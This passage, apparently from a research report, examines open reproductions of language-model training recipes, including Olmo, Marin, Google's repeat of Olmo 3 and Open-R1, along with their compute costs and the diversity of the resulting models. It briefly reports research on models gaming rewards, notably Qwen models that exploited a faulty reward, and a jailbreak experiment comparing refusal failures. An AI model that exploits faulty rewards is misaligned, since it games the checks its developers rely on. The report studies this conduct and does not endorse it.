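Neither Kim and colleagues nor Gray Swan compared the same pairs of models on both exam errors and cheating. Until someone does, whether two models agree on exam questions is weak evidence about whether they share a disposition. The jailbreak experiment gives a reason to expect that models can match on one and differ on the other, because changing the safety data altered which harmful requests a model refused even when its pretrained weights stayed the same.

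## OLMo and Open-R1: two ways of reproducing a published recipe

Several of the experiments on jailbreaks and hidden traits were possible only because developers had published their training data and code along with the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can use such a release to repeat the pretraining and start a new lineage. But people also use "open reproduction" for projects that need much less computing power. These repeat a published post-training method on a base model that someone else has pretrained, so they spread the method without adding a lineage.

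### What Ai2 publishes with Olmo

Ai2, a nonprofit in Seattle, released the first OLMo models in February 2024. Most earlier developers had released only weights and the code to run them. *OLMo* (2024) describes a release that also included the training data, the training and evaluation code, and detailed measurements from the training run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a second generation of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens.

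The third generation, now spelled Olmo, has models of 7 and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training. The models first train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens with more maths, code and worked answers, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. Ai2 published the exact tokens for every stage, the larger pools of text it drew them from, the checkpoints, the logs, and the code for cleaning the data. It did the same for the post-training examples. It also published a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining data for people who can't afford to train on all of it.

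Ai2 released the newest models in the family, the five Olmicro base models, on 30 November 2026. They have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights and come with 1,707 checkpoints. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest averages 56.5 on Ai2's own set of tests, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3, a slightly larger Hugging Face model trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 made Olmicro for researchers with modest hardware, so Olmo 3 remains the institute's most capable model.

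### How far fully open models are behind

Ettinger and colleagues compared the strongest version of Olmo 3 with two other fully open models and with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, whose training data is not public.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | LLM360 K2-V2 70B | Apertus 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
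| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |

Olmo beat Qwen3 in competition maths and lost on the other three tests, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Apertus, a Swiss model, does very badly on maths here mainly because its developers had not trained it to reason at length. Ai2's OLMo 2 scored 0.9 on the same maths test. The base models are closer together on a combined maths score: 39.7 for Apertus, 61.9 for Olmo 3, and 72.9 for an updated K2-V2 base released after Olmo 3.

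At this size, fully open models performed about as well as an open-weight model roughly eight months older. The gap is much larger at the top, because the leading open-weight models of late 2026 have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Brand and Lambert called Reflection's Beam, which has 501 billion weights, the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, but did not consider it the best open model overall. Between August and November 2026, Ai2 announced a robot simulator, climate models and satellite tools, but no larger successor to Olmo 3.

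Larger Olmo models may be coming. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, describes new training software for models with up to trillions of weights as part of the next generation of Olmo. But GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* reports that at least ten former Ai2 staff went to Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. When Ai2's chief executive left in March 2026, its board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." Ai2 still has a share in a $152 million research programme backed by Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. But only a few organisations publish complete recipes, so losing one would significantly reduce the supply.

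### Marin's larger runs

Marin, an open project involving Stanford and the nonprofit Open Athena, has moved the fastest to larger models. It publishes forecasts of its training results before a big run starts and lets anyone watch the run live. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's newest model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. The model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token.

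Marin had not yet shown how capable a finished assistant built on this base would be. Its best evidence is Snowball, a 67-billion-weight model it released in October. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer points out that very little good reinforcement learning data is public, and that other new labs buy theirs from brokers. A project that wants to publish everything can't do that, so the gap may come from post-training as much as from pretraining.

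Snowball was also the first Marin model to receive substantial contributions from people outside Open Athena and Stanford. They contributed post-training work and infrastructure, so even a project that publishes its whole pretraining recipe attracts more help with adapting the model than with repeating the pretraining.

### Google's repeat of Olmo 3

In September 2026, a Google Cloud team became the first outside group known to have fully repeated the pretraining of a modern Olmo model. The team used the run to test Google's training software on Google's chips, as described in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran et al., 2026), which also credits Ai2's team. It trained the 7-billion-weight model on 5.93 trillion tokens over 1.41 million steps, then repeated the second stage. The model's error followed Ai2's published curve and ended at the same level.

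At one point the copy appeared to outperform the original. Tests on text held out of training showed that a bug in the data loader had caused the copy to memorise its training data. A team with only the training curve could have mistakenly announced a better model.

Google's team started from Ai2's own random weights, saved before the first training step. Judging by the 150-model jailbreak experiment, the choice of starting weights probably matters little in practice. The team also trained from fresh random weights for about 50,000 steps, or 3.5 percent of the full run, and the error again stayed close to Ai2's.

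These comparisons show that the recipe works elsewhere, but two models with the same average error can still fail on different inputs. Google's team had no reason to check whether these two did, since it wanted to match the original.

People also borrow parts of Ai2's work. Ai2 (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark extended its FlexOlmo design for a Danish national project and replaced most of the design's full-size components with small adapters. This reuse of a design isn't evidence of a new pretraining run.

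### Open-R1 and the pieces DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 and described how it had trained the model, but it didn't release the training data or code. Hugging Face started Open-R1 within days to rebuild the missing pieces in public. A copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms sets out three steps:

1. Recreate the R1-Distill models by training on answers collected from R1.
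2. Recreate the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, a version DeepSeek trained without example answers.
3. Take a base model through several stages of training to a finished reasoning model.

Hugging Face's *Open-R1* team began by testing DeepSeek's distilled models itself, to check that it could match the scores DeepSeek had reported on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The 7-billion-weight model scored 91.8 percent against DeepSeek's reported 92.8, and the 14-billion-weight model scored 94.2 against 93.9. The smallest model scored 2.3 points lower than DeepSeek had reported. If testing alone can move a score by two points, nobody can tell whether a reproduction that scores within two points of the original is actually better or worse.

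By 26 May 2025 the team had completed the first step. It released 350,000 of R1's checked, worked solutions in maths, coding and science, along with a model trained on them. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* states that this model replicates the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Other groups focused on the reinforcement learning, and most of them also chose Qwen. ByteDance's DAPO and StepFun's Open-Reasoner-Zero started from Qwen2.5-32B, and TinyZero, a small Berkeley project, used Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion weights. These projects succeeded in reproducing the method, and DAPO scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47 percent for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on the same base.

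They changed the population of models very little. OpenR1-Distill-7B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B come from the same pretraining run and learned from the same teacher, so OpenR1-Distill-7B could have inherited flaws from both. Publishing the 350,000 solutions let people train other base models on them, including ones from other lineages, but that would make those lineages more alike because they would share a teacher.

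### Random rewards that taught Qwen maths

So many projects used Qwen as their base model that it was hard to tell which results came from the training method and which came from Qwen. To test this, Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained models with random rewards, whereas the usual method has software check each answer and reward the model when the answer is right.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. So nearly three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on telling the model which answers were right. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Qwen also improved when the rewards depended only on the format of an answer,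 and even when they favoured wrong answers.

It is odd that random rewards had any effect. Training makes the words of a rewarded answer more likely and those of an unrewarded answer less likely. If a coin toss decides the reward, the increases and decreases should cancel out over many answers.

Shao and colleagues thought that clipping, a standard safeguard, prevents them from cancelling. Clipping limits how far one round of training can move the probability of a token. Let p be the token's probability before the round and q its probability now. With a typical limit of 20 percent,

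upward pushes count only while q < 1.2p

downward pushes count only while q > 0.8p

If the probability p is 0.05, the limits are 0.06 and 0.04, and both can apply. If p is 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so upward pushes always count, while downward pushes stop counting at 0.72. On average, random rewards therefore make the model do more of what it already usually does. Qwen2.5-Math often worked through problems by writing something like code, and it was right more often when it did.

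Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest of the text for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was held after Qwen2.5's release, and on a new test only correct rewards gave stable improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that the training pushed the model towards retrieving stored answers.

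Neither explanation is settled. *Checking the Checkers* also reports a study in which clipping had too small an effect to teach a model anything and some models outside the Qwen family improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices. The studies used different prompts, which matters because a model can lose marks for putting its answer in the wrong place, so training that fixes only the format can look like better reasoning.

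*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) complicates the contrast between Qwen and OLMo. It describes reinforcement learning on OLMo 2 checkpoints from different points in training, using artificial school maths problems. The earliest checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved, but only with correct rewards. From the second stage of base training onwards, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. So whether random rewards can work seems to depend on what the base model has already learned, and they can work on an OLMo model too. Nobody outside Alibaba could repeat the experiment on Qwen without its intermediate checkpoints.

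The base model can also determine whether a model learns to cheat. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting a faulty reward even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size exploited it.

Results from a training method tested only on Qwen may not hold for other models, so testing it on a second lineage is worth the extra work. Ettinger and colleagues noted a more specific problem. The leading open methods for this kind of training had all relied on base models with undisclosed pretraining data, so nobody could rule out leaked test questions. They released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, with training problems that they had checked against the pretraining text.

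Developing methods on Qwen may also reduce the diversity of models, because those methods will tend to work best on Qwen, which gives the next developer another reason to choose it. This is a guess, as none of these studies measured how people choose a base model.

### What each route costs

A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of tokens. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. For Olmo 3 32B's first stage, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Marin's model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion per token, so it needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning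 follows the same formula and takes little compute because D is small.

The table converts published training times to dollars, using Ai2's price of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chips and an assumed price of $5 an hour for the newer chips used for Olmicro and Marin.

| Project | Chip hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Altering existing weights** | | |
| A week of fine-tuning on eight H100s | 1,344 | $2,700 |
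| One fine-tuning run of Olmo 3 32B | 9,216 | $18,000 |
| Extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 113,000 | $230,000 |
| **Pretraining from random weights** | | |
| Olmicro 275M | 192 | $1,000 |
| Olmicro 2.7B, all stages | 21,500 | $110,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, first stage | 214,000 | $430,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, including post-training | 1.38 million | $2.75 million |
| Marin 535B | 1.47 million | $7.4 million |

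The first row uses eight H100s because Hugging Face's *open r1* sets up its training commands for a machine of that size. The week is only an illustration. The row also leaves out running R1 to produce the training examples, which Hugging Face has already done. The Olmo 3 7B figure comes from Ai2's reported speed of 7,700 tokens per second per chip, and the Marin figure comes from the planned 80 days on 768 chips.

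Starting a new lineage can take less compute than fine-tuning an existing model. The smallest Olmicro takes about a day to pretrain on one machine, but few people would choose it for real work. For a model with 32 billion weights, the first stage of pretraining took about a hundred times as many chip hours as one fine-tuning run. Most organisations that want a capable model will therefore adapt an existing one.

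These prices are for a run that goes roughly to plan. At Ai2's reported speed, the first stage of Olmo 3 32B should have taken about 780,000 chip hours, but crashes and other interruptions raised the total to about 977,000. The figures also exclude salaries and the experiments that led to the recipe. Ai2 developed its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the 32B model. Anyone who repeats the published recipe can skip most of those experiments, which is probably the largest saving that full openness offers.

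### How many runs came from open recipes

Fully open recipes have led to a fair number of new pretraining runs if the developers' own runs are counted, but other people have seldom repeated the recipes.

| Kind of run | Runs found | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own run, made in the open | At least 21 | Olmicro (5), Marin (5), OLMo 2 (4), Olmo 3 (2), Apertus (2), Gaperon (2), LLM360 K2-V2 (1) |
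| Another organisation's full repeat of a large run | 1 | Google's Olmo 3 7B |
| Repeats of small models for experiments | 6 | DataDecide 1B (4), Pythia-160M (2) |

The first row leaves out the original OLMo models and the 1,050 small models in DataDecide. Google's unfinished run from fresh weights isn't in the table either. The six small repeats come from the jailbreak experiment and the Pythia study of hidden traits.

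That leaves one complete repeat of a large run in the nearly three years since the first OLMo, while Qwen has more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. The true number of repeats may be higher, because a company could repeat a recipe privately. But a company that spent $430,000 on a pretraining run would usually have some reason to mention it.

Open recipes have more influence when developers reuse their parts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces OLMo 2's pretraining text to three collections, two of which came from other groups. Nvidia publishes most of the data for its Nemotron models, and the makers of the German-English model from July 2026 used a Nemotron design unchanged. These runs create lineages, but it is much harder to say how many of them would have happened without the open material. An institute like Ai2 was going to pretrain a model anyway, so all of its runs might have happened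 regardless.

### Copying the errors along with the recipe

Someone who repeats a recipe faithfully also repeats the errors and gaps in its data. Google's team counted it as a success that the copy behaved like the original, but someone seeking diversity would want the copy to behave differently.

The jailbreak experiment suggests that this objection is mostly right. Separate runs on the same data had a failure correlation of 0.811, which makes a model and its faithful copy equivalent to about 1.1 independent models. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3's second training stage deliberately includes written-out reasoning, and its post-training data includes synthetic examples with long reasoning. A copy that repeated the whole recipe would learn from the same synthetic examples, so it could share any faults in them as well as the web's errors.

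But developers don't have to follow a published recipe exactly. If they have the data, they can search it for the source of a fault, remove or replace the documents responsible, and train again. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have already used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Users of a weights-only model could also find such a gap, but they would have to guess whether the pretraining text or the post-training caused it. They could only patch the finished weights, and a patch may not last. Perplexity's repair of a distilled R1 model partly failed after quantization.

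Small changes to a published recipe may not make a model much more independent. In the jailbreak experiment, switching to a different but overlapping data recipe added little to the effect of a new run. A developer who wanted a model that fails differently would probably have to change much of the recipe.

Changing a recipe substantially would throw away much of what makes it useful, which is the evidence that it works. Dial describes this trade-off at Marin, whose two previous large runs had finished within 1 percent of their predicted error and without sudden jumps. A substantially different design would have lost that track record, so it needed a bigger advantage elsewhere to be worth trying. Marin also wanted a design similar to those in published research, so that it could use other people's findings about reinforcement learning. It had only one chance to use the chips before December,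 so it stayed fairly close to the design it had already used.
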